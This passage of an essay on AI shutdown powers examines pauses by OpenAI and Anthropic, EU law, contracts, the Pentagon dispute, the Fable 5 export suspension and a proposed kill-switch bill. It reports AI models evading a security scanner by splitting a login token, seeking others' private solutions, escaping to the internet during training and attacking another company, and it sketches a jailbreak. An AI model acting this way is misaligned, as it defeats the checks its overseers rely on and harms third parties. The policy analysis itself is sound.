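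In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. When a security scanner detected a login token and blocked it, the model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program was running.

OpenAI cut off access after incidents like these. It wrote new tests based on them, trained the model to retain its instructions over longer sessions, and built a monitor that evaluates an entire session instead of one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

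In the post, OpenAI doesn't say who made these decisions, only that "we paused" and later that "we concluded" access could resume. It might have been Altman, someone he had designated, or a research manager with no formal role in the framework. OpenAI was clearer about small stops. The new monitor can pause a single session, and the employee using the model then decides whether to continue.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic reported in its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that after the breaches it had halted external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities. It had also paused, for several weeks, some of the riskier environments in which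 it trains models by trial and error. Like OpenAI, Anthropic presented these measures as the company's decisions.

The two cases show that developers will sometimes stop their own work without a government order, but they are weak evidence for the rest of the argument for senior control. One of the main attractions of senior control was that a named person answers for the decision, and OpenAI did not publicly name anyone. Staff may know who decided, and that might be enough for running the company, but it isn't enough for holding the company to account afterwards.

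More importantly, neither pause took a product away from a customer. When OpenAI's employees went back to an older model, no clinic lost a service and no client could claim a breach of contract. The harms that are supposed to justify a senior decision-maker were mostly absent, so these cases are weak evidence of how such a person would act when a pause would cause them.

### Slow decisions

Committees take time to assemble. If it takes two hours to get five executives on a call, the retailer's faulty refund agent will have given away £19,200 before the discussion starts, compared with £7,200 during the engineer's 45-minute wait. Some of the executives will then need an explanation of what a refund agent is.

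A defender of senior control can leave the first two hours to the on-call engineer and still reserve most of the decision. The engineer pauses refunds, and the executives decide whether to withdraw the agent, what to tell customers, and how long to keep paying people to do its work. OpenAI's handling of an incident in September 2026 roughly followed this pattern. A model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the live internet. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a human responder was looking at the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. That gave senior people plenty of time to meet.

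OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* reserves final decisions to the chief executive, but in practice the company has let people further down make at least some quick stops in research. Since August, its safety, security and research teams are expected to pause suspicious activity themselves if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

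When the equipment for stopping a system gets faster, the time spent deciding makes up a larger share of the delay. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes OpenAI's Control Room, which can cut off a research job's access to a model within 35 seconds of a decision by a person or monitoring program to stop the job. If the decision takes two hours, it hardly matters whether the cutoff takes 35 seconds or five minutes.

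Slow committees can also lose track of what they are supposed to control. MIT CISR, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a company it calls FinCo, whose governance of generative AI swung from unchecked adoption to paralysis. Vendors went directly to business leaders who were making no progress through official channels, and unauthorised use spread more widely than before. The board had to order a redesign. The case is about approvals, but it also matters for stops, because a committee can't withdraw a system it doesn't know the company is running. Wallace (2026) makes a related complaint in *How to Make AI Governance Effective Long Before a Review*, that most organisations treat governance as a checkpoint where somebody judges what others have already built. By the time of that review, the builders already have customers waiting.

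### Commercial interest

Having a duty officer on call can solve much of the problem of speed. Commercial interest is harder to deal with. Senior people are suited to the decision because they know what a stop will cost and will have to explain the lost revenue, but this also gives them reasons to avoid one.

OpenAI's critics say that this is already happening there. California has sued the company, alleging a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, ITPro reported. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. The lawsuit gives only one side, and the facts about the team are in doubt. But the written structure offers little reassurance, because the chief executive appoints the people who advise him and may disregard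 their advice.

He also has considerable room to interpret the rules. The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model with "Critical" hacking abilities until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026, the company determined that Astra, a model it was developing, might have such abilities. OpenAI said it paused many workloads involving Astra but continued some training and testing that met its new security requirements. That may have been consistent with the framework, if the new requirements amounted to a Critical standard. The company's own leadership had the final say on whether they did.

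However, these companies have accepted real delays. OpenAI wrote that its security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it paused one kind of training for two weeks on models that it intended to release. It later held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and so gave up revenue from the model, at least for a while. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks and said that the decision had nothing to do with safety incidents. These are the companies' own accounts, and some of OpenAI's delays came after its agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, when caution was also good publicity. Even so, executives do sometimes choose the expensive option. They probably find it easier to withhold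 a new model than to withdraw one that customers use every day.

Competition puts pressure even on a well-meaning executive. InfoCom also reported OpenAI's complaint that it had put itself at a competitive disadvantage by stopping training of its best models, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its own, provided that it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Unlike an on-call engineer who sees a model misbehaving, a chief executive has reason to consider what rivals have released, and arguably should, since a stop that sends customers to a more careless company might leave them worse off. But a chief executive could use the same argument against almost any stop.

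A modest change to rules like OpenAI's would help. The rules could let the chair of the advisory group pause a deployed model on her own authority, and let the chief executive overrule her in writing, with a copy to the board's committee. He would still make the final decision and could still weigh the contracts and the competition, but the model would stay off until he signed an order to turn it back on.

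## The case for giving the switch to the organisation that uses the system

A hospital that distrusts a model can stop using it on its own wards without affecting other customers, whereas a developer that withdraws the model takes it away from all of them. The hospital only has to find out whether the model is doing badly with its own patients, which is much easier than finding out whether the model is faulty in general.

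### What the deployer knows and owes

The deployer will often learn of harm first, because its own customers or patients suffer it. A bank that uses a lending model knows which applicants it accepted and can see a year later which of them repaid, while the company that built the model may see only applications and scores.

Deployers also have duties to the people their systems affect. A hospital owes its patients competent care whichever software it has bought, and a bank can't normally defend itself against a discrimination claim by blaming its supplier. It would be odd to hold an organisation responsible for a harm but require it to get a supplier's permission before stopping the system that causes it.

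The deployer also runs the fallback. A bank, for example, knows how many loan officers it has to review applications if the model is stopped. The developer doesn't know whether stopping the model on a Friday afternoon would delay applicants by a day or a month, and it can't lend the bank any staff.

A mistaken stop also does less damage, because only one business loses the model.

### The sepsis alerts at the University of Michigan

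Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The University of Michigan Hospital used a model from Epic Systems, a company that sells electronic medical records, to warn staff about patients who might be developing it. In April 2020 the model produced a run of false alerts because Covid-19 had changed the hospital's mix of patients and the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis that the model relied on.

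*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), describes how a hospital's clinical AI committee, chaired by one of the letter's authors, decided to stop using a model that produced sepsis alerts. Dataset shift is a mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. The letter does not mention a replacement. Nurses and doctors presumably went back to looking for sepsis without the alerts, which they could do because the model had only advised them.

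Epic would have been badly placed to make this decision. According to the letter, the cause was a change in the patients, not the software, so an engineer at Epic who inspected the model might have found nothing wrong with it. A hospital with few Covid patients might still have found the same alerts useful that month.

It was a fairly easy case, though, because staff notice when false alarms interrupt them. If the model had started to miss sepsis instead, the wards would have been quieter than usual, and the committee might have needed months of records to discover why patients were doing worse.

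Duke University's health system set up a more systematic arrangement soon afterwards. Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for the oversight and local deployment of safe and high-quality prediction models*, report that it had brought 52 models under one governance process since January 2021. Before anyone relies on a model, it goes through a "silent" trial, in which it runs on current patients but clinicians don't see its output. The hospital keeps monitoring the model afterwards. This monitoring could catch the quiet failures that nurses can't. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI also advised hospitals to set up governance for their AI tools and to keep checking their quality in use. Duke has statisticians who can do this, but a small rural hospital may have one person who looks after all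 its computers. The right to switch off a model is worth less to that hospital because it will seldom know when to use it.

### What only the developer can see

Some faults are too rare for any one deployer to find. Suppose the lending model makes a serious mistake in one application in 10,000. A bank that handles 500 applications a month will see one such mistake every 20 months on average, and will probably put it down to bad luck. Across 2,000 similar banks, the mistake will happen about 100 times a month. If the banks report their mistakes or share their data with the developer, it can recognise a pattern that no single bank could.

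The developer can also repair the model. Michigan's committee could switch the alerts off, but a hospital usually has no means of retraining a supplier's model. When a hospital finds a fault, switching the system off protects only its own patients. Other hospitals with the same fault will keep using the system until they find the fault themselves or somebody tells them.

Some deployers don't want to stop a harmful system. The claim that a deployer owes duties to the people affected fits a hospital quite well, but it fits very badly for a landlord who uses a scoring tool to reject tenants because of their religion, since he bought the tool to cause that harm. His supplier may be the only party both able and willing to cut him off.

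The case for giving the switch to the deployer is partly compatible with the case for giving it to the developer. The deployer's knowledge helps decide whether its own organisation should use the system, while the developer's helps decide whether anyone should. Each could therefore have the right to stop the system, as far as its own control extends, without the other's consent. It is still hard to make them share what they know and to decide how far the developer may intervene in a customer's operations.

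### How EU law divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act follows roughly that plan for "high-risk" systems. These are systems used for certain sensitive purposes, such as deciding who gets credit or a job, or as safety components in regulated products such as medical devices. The bank's lending model would count as high-risk, but the retailer's refund agent almost certainly would not.

Article 14 requires the developer to supply a high-risk system in a form that lets the people who oversee it, where appropriate, interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. The system must then halt in a safe state. For the lending model, this might mean that half-processed applications wait for a loan officer instead of being refused.

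The European Commission's *Article 20* sets out what the developer must do once the system is on the market. If the developer has reason to think that the system doesn't comply with the Act, it must "immediately take the necessary corrective actions". Depending on the case, it must make the system comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. It must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the developer must immediately investigate the causes with the deployer that reported the problem.

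Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer that has "reason to consider" that the system may present such a risk, even when staff follow the instructions, "shall suspend the use of that system". It must also inform the developer or distributor and the regulator without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must inform the developer first, then the distributor and the regulator.

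The bank must stop using the lending model once it has reason to suspect a risk. It doesn't have to prove that the model breaks the law or wait for the developer to agree. This duty goes further than a right to stop, because it also binds a manager who would rather keep lending. The duty to report also helps solve the problem of rare faults, because the developer hears from each bank that suspends the model.

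The Act does not specify who at the bank should decide. Deployers must give oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" but remain free to organise their own resources, according to the text reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. The word "authority" probably rules out an overseer who can only email someone else about a problem, but it would allow a branch manager, a committee or an engineer on call.

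It is also not always obvious who the developer is. The Act's term is "provider", which includes anyone who has a system developed and puts it into service under their own name, according to the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. A bank that builds its own lending system on a rented general-purpose model may therefore have to suspend the system as its user and correct it as its provider, even though it can't retrain the underlying model.

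None of this applied in 2026. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. All three articles now apply from these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists in its Annex III, which include credit scoring.
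- 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices.

The amendment may also shift the balance somewhat towards deployers. For certain Annex I products, the Commission can limit Articles 14 and 20 where other product law already gives at least equal protection. It must specify which ones by 2 August 2027. Article 26 isn't among the articles it can limit, so a hospital will still have to suspend a risky device even if the Commission limits the manufacturer's duties.

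Older systems are largely exempt from the new obligations. If a developer lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design stays the same. A significant design change brings in the full rules. As a result, a developer that properly fixes a deep fault in an old system may take on a good deal of new paperwork.

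### What the contract decides

None of this helps the retailer, because its refund agent isn't high-risk. Its position depends on its contracts and on where the model runs.

| How the retailer gets the model | What the retailer can stop | What the developer can stop |
|---|---|---|
| From the developer's own servers | Its agent, by cutting the connection | The retailer's access, or every customer's |
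| Through a cloud company | Its agent, by cutting the connection | Whatever its agreement with the cloud company allows |
| Inside a supplier's helpdesk software | The whole helpdesk, or the AI alone if there is a setting for it | The supplier's access, and with it that of all the supplier's customers |
| As a copy on the retailer's machines | Everything | Nothing |

A deployer hardly needs a contractual right to stop using a system, but it does need one to stop without a penalty. If the retailer has promised to buy a minimum amount of usage each month, it pays for the model whether or not the agent is running, so an engineer who wants to keep refunds off over a long weekend will face pressure from finance. A clause that suspends the payments during a genuine safety pause would remove that pressure. Developers may resist it because a customer could invent a safety concern whenever business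 was slow, and they could reasonably ask for an incident report in return.

The developer's right to suspend the retailer matters more. A clause that allows suspension "at any time, for any reason" would let the developer act quickly on a real danger, but it would also let it switch off the agent over an unpaid invoice. A narrower clause would list the grounds for suspension, such as a legal order, an attack on the service, a breach of the usage rules or a serious fault in the model. For most of these, the retailer would want notice so it can bring in staff to process refunds by hand.

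If the developer finds the fault in the refund agent but has promised 24 hours' notice before any suspension, the retailer could lose £230,400 during the notice period, at £160 a minute. An exception for emergencies fixes this, provided that the developer also has a telephone number that somebody answers, because nobody will see a formal notice sent to the purchasing department's inbox on a Saturday night.

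*Version pinning* is the right to stay on a named version of a model until the customer chooses to move. It lets the retailer test a new version before its agent depends on it, and roll back if the new one turns out worse. Otherwise, the developer may change the model and the retailer may find out from its customers. But a pinned customer also keeps the old version's faults, and the developer can't make it accept a repair, even for a dangerous weakness. A sensible contract might let the retailer decline ordinary improvements but let the developer retire a version it has found unsafe, at short notice and with written reasons.

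All this is harder when the model comes inside someone else's product. A retailer that buys helpdesk software has a contract with the software supplier and probably none with the developer. Without one, it can't pin the model to a particular version, and it may not even know which model it is using. It would have to ask the supplier for a way to turn off the AI while keeping the rest of the helpdesk running, for early warning of model changes, and for a promise to pass on anything the developer reports. A large retailer might get these terms, but a small one will usually have to accept or reject the supplier's standard contract as it stands.

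### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US Department of Defense told the courts that Anthropic might disable Claude Gov, the version of its AI model Claude for national security agencies, during military operations.

The quarrel began over contract terms in autumn 2025, when the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. The department had been using Claude under a policy that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military decisions and said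 he was designating it a supply chain risk.

Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security* quotes a filing in which the department warned that Anthropic "could attempt to disable its technology", or alter the model's behaviour before or during an operation, if it felt that its red lines were being crossed. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, told the California court that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to a red line. If so, an officer might have had to wait for a company executive to answer in the middle of an operation.

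The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the department, makes the department's case more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It argues that a supplier that can withhold or alter access to critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. A hospital could make the same argument about the company that runs its sepsis model.

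Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic told an appeals court that once the Pentagon had deployed a model, the company had no visibility into it, no technical control over it and no "kill switch".

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the California court found that Anthropic couldn't "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model or see the department's prompts. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores, and the monitor can't intervene. The two prohibitions existed only in the contract, and the company had no technical way to enforce them. Anthropic also couldn't use an update to gain access unnoticed, because a new version is a whole new model, which cloud companies and the department test before they approve it. This evidence came from Anthropic, but the department had every opportunity to rebut it and didn't. By then the government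 had backed away from the claim about secret access and was arguing mainly that it couldn't trust the company. Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism.

A month later, on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under another statute by two votes to one. The government had abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, but the majority thought it sufficient that the company trained the model and could in theory push updates to it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority counted training a model to refuse certain tasks as manipulating it, because the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*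 (2026) quotes the opinion. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law didn't cover a contractor's honest and open enforcement of its restrictions, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

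So neither ruling depends on a supplier being able to switch off a model already in use. The courts differed over the influence a supplier has earlier, when it decides what the next model will refuse to do. A customer can limit that influence by testing a model before accepting it, but can't remove it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its staff's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and its contractors to fix this. A customer that wants to avoid such surprises needs version pinning, its own tests and a second supplier, and the department in effect already had the first two.

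The drawback of the department's control is that if Anthropic discovered a dangerous fault in a deployed version of Claude Gov, it could warn the department but couldn't stop the model. By contrast, Anthropic can cut off every user of its commercial service, as it did in June after the Commerce Department's order.

The two prohibitions are also a hard test of the argument that deployers should decide because they owe duties to the people affected. Americans under surveillance don't choose the department's software and might never learn that it was used on them. The government argues that elected officials, not a company, should judge what is lawful and necessary. Anthropic argues that the model isn't reliable enough for such uses, which a developer is well placed to know. Both could be right, and a contract is a poor way to settle the disagreement, particularly when the supplier can't see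 whether the customer is keeping to the terms.

Even so, the department could not stop using Claude at once, although it had the legal right and the technical control to do so. Hegseth had said that the military would stop "immediately", but he also allowed a six-month phase-out to avoid disrupting critical operations, as Fortune (2026) reported. At the time, the military was reportedly using Claude to process intelligence and targeting data in its war with Iran.

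## The case for government power to order a shutdown

Stopping an AI system hurts its developer and deployer, but leaving it running may harm people who are customers of neither. Suppose criminals use a developer's model to break into small firms' computer networks. The model earns the developer $3 million a day, and the break-ins cost the victims $5 million a day. The victims can't take their business elsewhere, because they never bought anything from the developer. They could sue, but that takes years, and most of them will never find out which model the criminals used. An executive who looks only at the company's accounts will keep the model on sale, even though an official who also counted the victims' losses would want it stopped.

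Competition makes it more tempting for companies to delay withdrawing a faulty model. If two rival models have the same fault, the first company to withdraw loses customers to the other, and the harm continues. OpenAI had a similar complaint when it paused training on its own. A government could order both companies to withdraw their models on the same day.

DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that several large developers have agreed to show American authorities new AI tools before release. The commitment is voluntary and doesn't oblige them to build a kill switch.

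Some people in the industry agree that the government should have this power. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a frontier model if third-party assessment finds its risks unacceptable. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, noted that Amodei published this days before the government shut down two of Anthropic's models.

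### Poor information, politics and vague triggers

Officials know less about most AI systems than the companies that build and use them do. They usually hear of a fault from others, who may be competitors with something to gain or researchers who have seen only part of the problem. They also can't easily tell what depends on the system. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that a kill switch could cause economic harm if somebody triggered it "too aggressively or without clear standards".

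A government can also misuse the power, possibly without exercising it, because a developer that knows officials can shut down its main product has reason to give way in other disputes with them. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over contract terms would have been different if the same administration had held an undisputed right to switch off Claude.

Clear triggers would reduce both dangers, but they are hard to write. A shutdown allowed only after people have died would come too late, but a law that allows one whenever a model poses "a risk" covers every model, since researchers keep finding ways around safeguards. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues from the free-market side that all software has vulnerabilities that need patching, and that a government that can shut down a laboratory whenever one surfaces has a very broad power.

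In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of R Street raises a different worry, that companies might satisfy the government's requirements and stop there, "as opposed to competing on safety". This is a better argument against detailed safety rules than against a duty to keep an off switch. ITPro cites a survey by Kiteworks, a software company, in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Most of them presumably work for deployers, which a law aimed at developers wouldn't cover, but even a low common standard would be better than none.

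### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

The American government shut down an AI model before Congress debated the power to order a shutdown. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

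Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, then found a *jailbreak*, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. By phrasing their requests in a certain way, they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. The government learned of their report.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). If it had kept the service running for Americans, some foreign nationals would have got through, and each of them might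 have put the company in breach, so within hours it cut off access for everyone.

The models came back in stages:

- On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations.
- On 30 June it lifted the export controls on both models.
- On 1 July Fable 5 returned for users worldwide.

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days and was then unavailable for nineteen.

### What the two sides said about the evidence

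Much of this account comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play down the fault. The Commerce Department's letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, does little to balance it. According to *Is Access to Fable an Export?* in the Harvard Law Review, the letter cites a rule about military-intelligence uses but doesn't explain which such uses the models made possible.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave a fuller version of the government's case, which Rozenshtein summarises. According to Sacks, a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had shown officials the jailbreak, and the administration asked Anthropic to fix it or pull the model. He said Anthropic refused, so the government turned to export controls as a last resort. He also said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

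Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow and the vulnerabilities as minor. It ran the same tests on other models, and several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also reproduce the one demonstrated exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If this is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did very little to hinder attackers, because they could have switched to another model immediately.

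Anthropic ran these tests itself. But it also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic represented the researchers fairly, the department's own specialists thought well of the safeguards that the department treated as inadequate in its letter.

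The most important difference between the two accounts is over Anthropic's alleged refusal to fix or pull the model. Anthropic's post of 30 June doesn't mention any such request before the order. If officials asked and the company refused, this is close to the case that supporters of an outside power have in mind, in which a developer keeps selling a product that the government thinks is dangerous. If they didn't ask, the government skipped the easiest step. The fault was at least real enough that Anthropic later trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though the filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

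A brief pause would have been easier to defend than a nineteen-day one. An engineer could have run Amazon's prompts on other models over the weekend to show officials whether Fable 5 was unusually dangerous. Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which might help in future cases.

The Pentagon was also fighting Anthropic in court at the time, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the export order as proof that he had been right to expel the company from the Pentagon. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. None of this proves that the order was a punishment. The warning came from one of Anthropic's main investors, which had little to gain from hurting it, and the government reversed its decision in under three weeks. But an order against one company loses the advantage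 of treating rivals alike, and it gives everyone else reason to suspect a grudge.

### An export law used as a kill switch

The order used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it now needs a licence to export something. The department had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. No one had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before.

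The legal difficulty was whether anyone had exported anything. When a person in France types a question into Fable 5, the model's weights stay on the server, and only an answer reaches France. American rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, but a user who reads an answer never sees the weights or the code. The department has traditionally treated remote use of software as a service that these rules don't cover. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

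In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless points out that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that they exist to govern products with both civilian and military uses, such as frontier models. The department might also argue that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers, which Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing. *Harvard Law Review* finds the copying argument weak, because the same rules don't treat giving a foreigner a program's machine-readable form as a release, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it.

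The provision about military-intelligence uses was an odd choice too. It concerns users from specific countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order applied to citizens of every foreign country. The department also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology, which fits the order better.

A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. By then the legal doubts had made no practical difference to Anthropic's users, because Anthropic had received the letter on a Friday evening, had only hours to decide whether to obey, and complied. In practice, the American government therefore already had the power to shut down a leading model, whatever a court might eventually have decided.

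Export law was a poor tool for ordering a shutdown. The order affected Anthropic's American users only because the company couldn't tell them apart from foreign users. A developer that learned to verify nationality could comply with the next order by cutting off only foreigners, and the model would keep running even if it was helping Americans attack hospitals in Ohio. The order also risked locking out some of the people who could repair the fault. Rozenshtein warns that a control on the weights would bar Anthropic employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, possibly including researchers needed for the repair.

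Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticises the government for choosing the fastest and "least answerable instrument it had". Only ten days earlier, the White House had adopted a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before release and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, argues that the shutdown hurt the defenders it was supposed to help and angered Europeans. In Britain, Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* concludes that a letter from a foreign government can cut off a country's access to the technology without warning.

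### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill introduced on 23 July 2026 by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would give the government an explicit power to order a shutdown under written conditions. The sponsors had drafted the bill by 13 July, the date on the printed text, which was eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. They may have timed the announcement to use the publicity, but the earlier date counts against the claim, made by critics to Reason, that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to the attack.

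Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), an AI system counts as "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company is a "covered entity" if it operates such a system, or another system that contains one, and offers the technology to others, for example as an online service. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

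This limits the bill to a few large firms. It would exclude a new company in its first year of sales, however powerful its model, and probably a company that only publishes its weights for download. The retailer with the faulty refund agent would not come close to qualifying. But a software supplier that builds a rented model into its own product could be a covered entity if it sold enough, even though it couldn't switch off the underlying model.

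The secretary of homeland security would have to update these definitions by rule within 90 days, and then every year. The secretary would have to consider the burden on small businesses, how a developer distributes its weights, and any other factors he or she finds relevant. This power would let the government close gaps as the technology changes, but it would also let an administration change the definitions to cover a company it disliked.

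Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut it down entirely. The secretary must also consider requiring a graduated response, which might start with throttling and include a return to an earlier version. Companies would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days. The bill defines four kinds:

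- Someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something that its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- The system hides an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

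The second kind is clear but comes late, because at least ten people must already have died or the damage must have reached $100 million. The fourth is much vaguer. The bill gives some serious examples, such as a system that gets unauthorised access to its own weights, but doesn't limit the definition to them. Under a literal reading, a chatbot that tried to prolong conversations when its developer wanted short ones would be a loss-of-control scenario. Only an unreasonable official would shut it down for that, but a trigger is meant to restrain such officials.

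The secretary of homeland security has the power to order a stop, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The secretary must consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence but doesn't need their agreement. All three are political appointees of the same president. If the secretary of homeland security determines that a covered incident has occurred, he or she may order the company to act in proportion to "the nature and immediacy of such incident", up to a full shutdown. The company must preserve the weights and records, warn affected users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The secretary must then verify this and report to Congress.

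If an order arrived at noon on a Monday, the company would have until noon on Wednesday to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the model would stay off in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. The bill doesn't require a judge's approval beforehand, and it sets no end date for an order.

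That is fast enough for an emergency, but harsh on the company if the secretary is wrong. A company might be able to persuade the court to suspend the order early, but the bill doesn't guarantee it. A short expiry date, with a judge's approval needed for any extension, would protect companies from mistaken orders without delaying justified ones.

A company that broke the law could be fined up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if it violated an emergency order. The larger fine would ruin a company with annual revenue of $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day. A company with annual revenue of $40 billion, or about $110 million a day, would lose less than a fifth of the revenue it kept by disobeying. The secretary can impose either fine only after giving the company notice and the opportunity for a hearing. The attorney general could seek a quicker result by asking a federal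 district court to intervene.

The government would still depend on the company to operate the switch, DW notes. Colgan and colleagues at Brown University studied whether officials could cut the power to an escaped system. They likewise concluded that if a firm refused to act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. An order would also reach only the company that received it. In USA Today's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen said that an agent consists of a model and a small program that calls on it. If one company's model goes offline, the program can switch to another company's, including one in China.

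The bill would not have authorised the Fable 5 order. Amazon's researchers showed that the model could help an attacker, but there were no reported deaths, no large losses, and no sign that it had resisted shutdown, hidden anything or pursued goals of its own. In that respect, the bill's trigger is narrower than the standard the Commerce Department applied. But the bill doesn't amend export law, so an administration that couldn't meet its conditions could still send a letter under export law.

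### An incident that starts in a test

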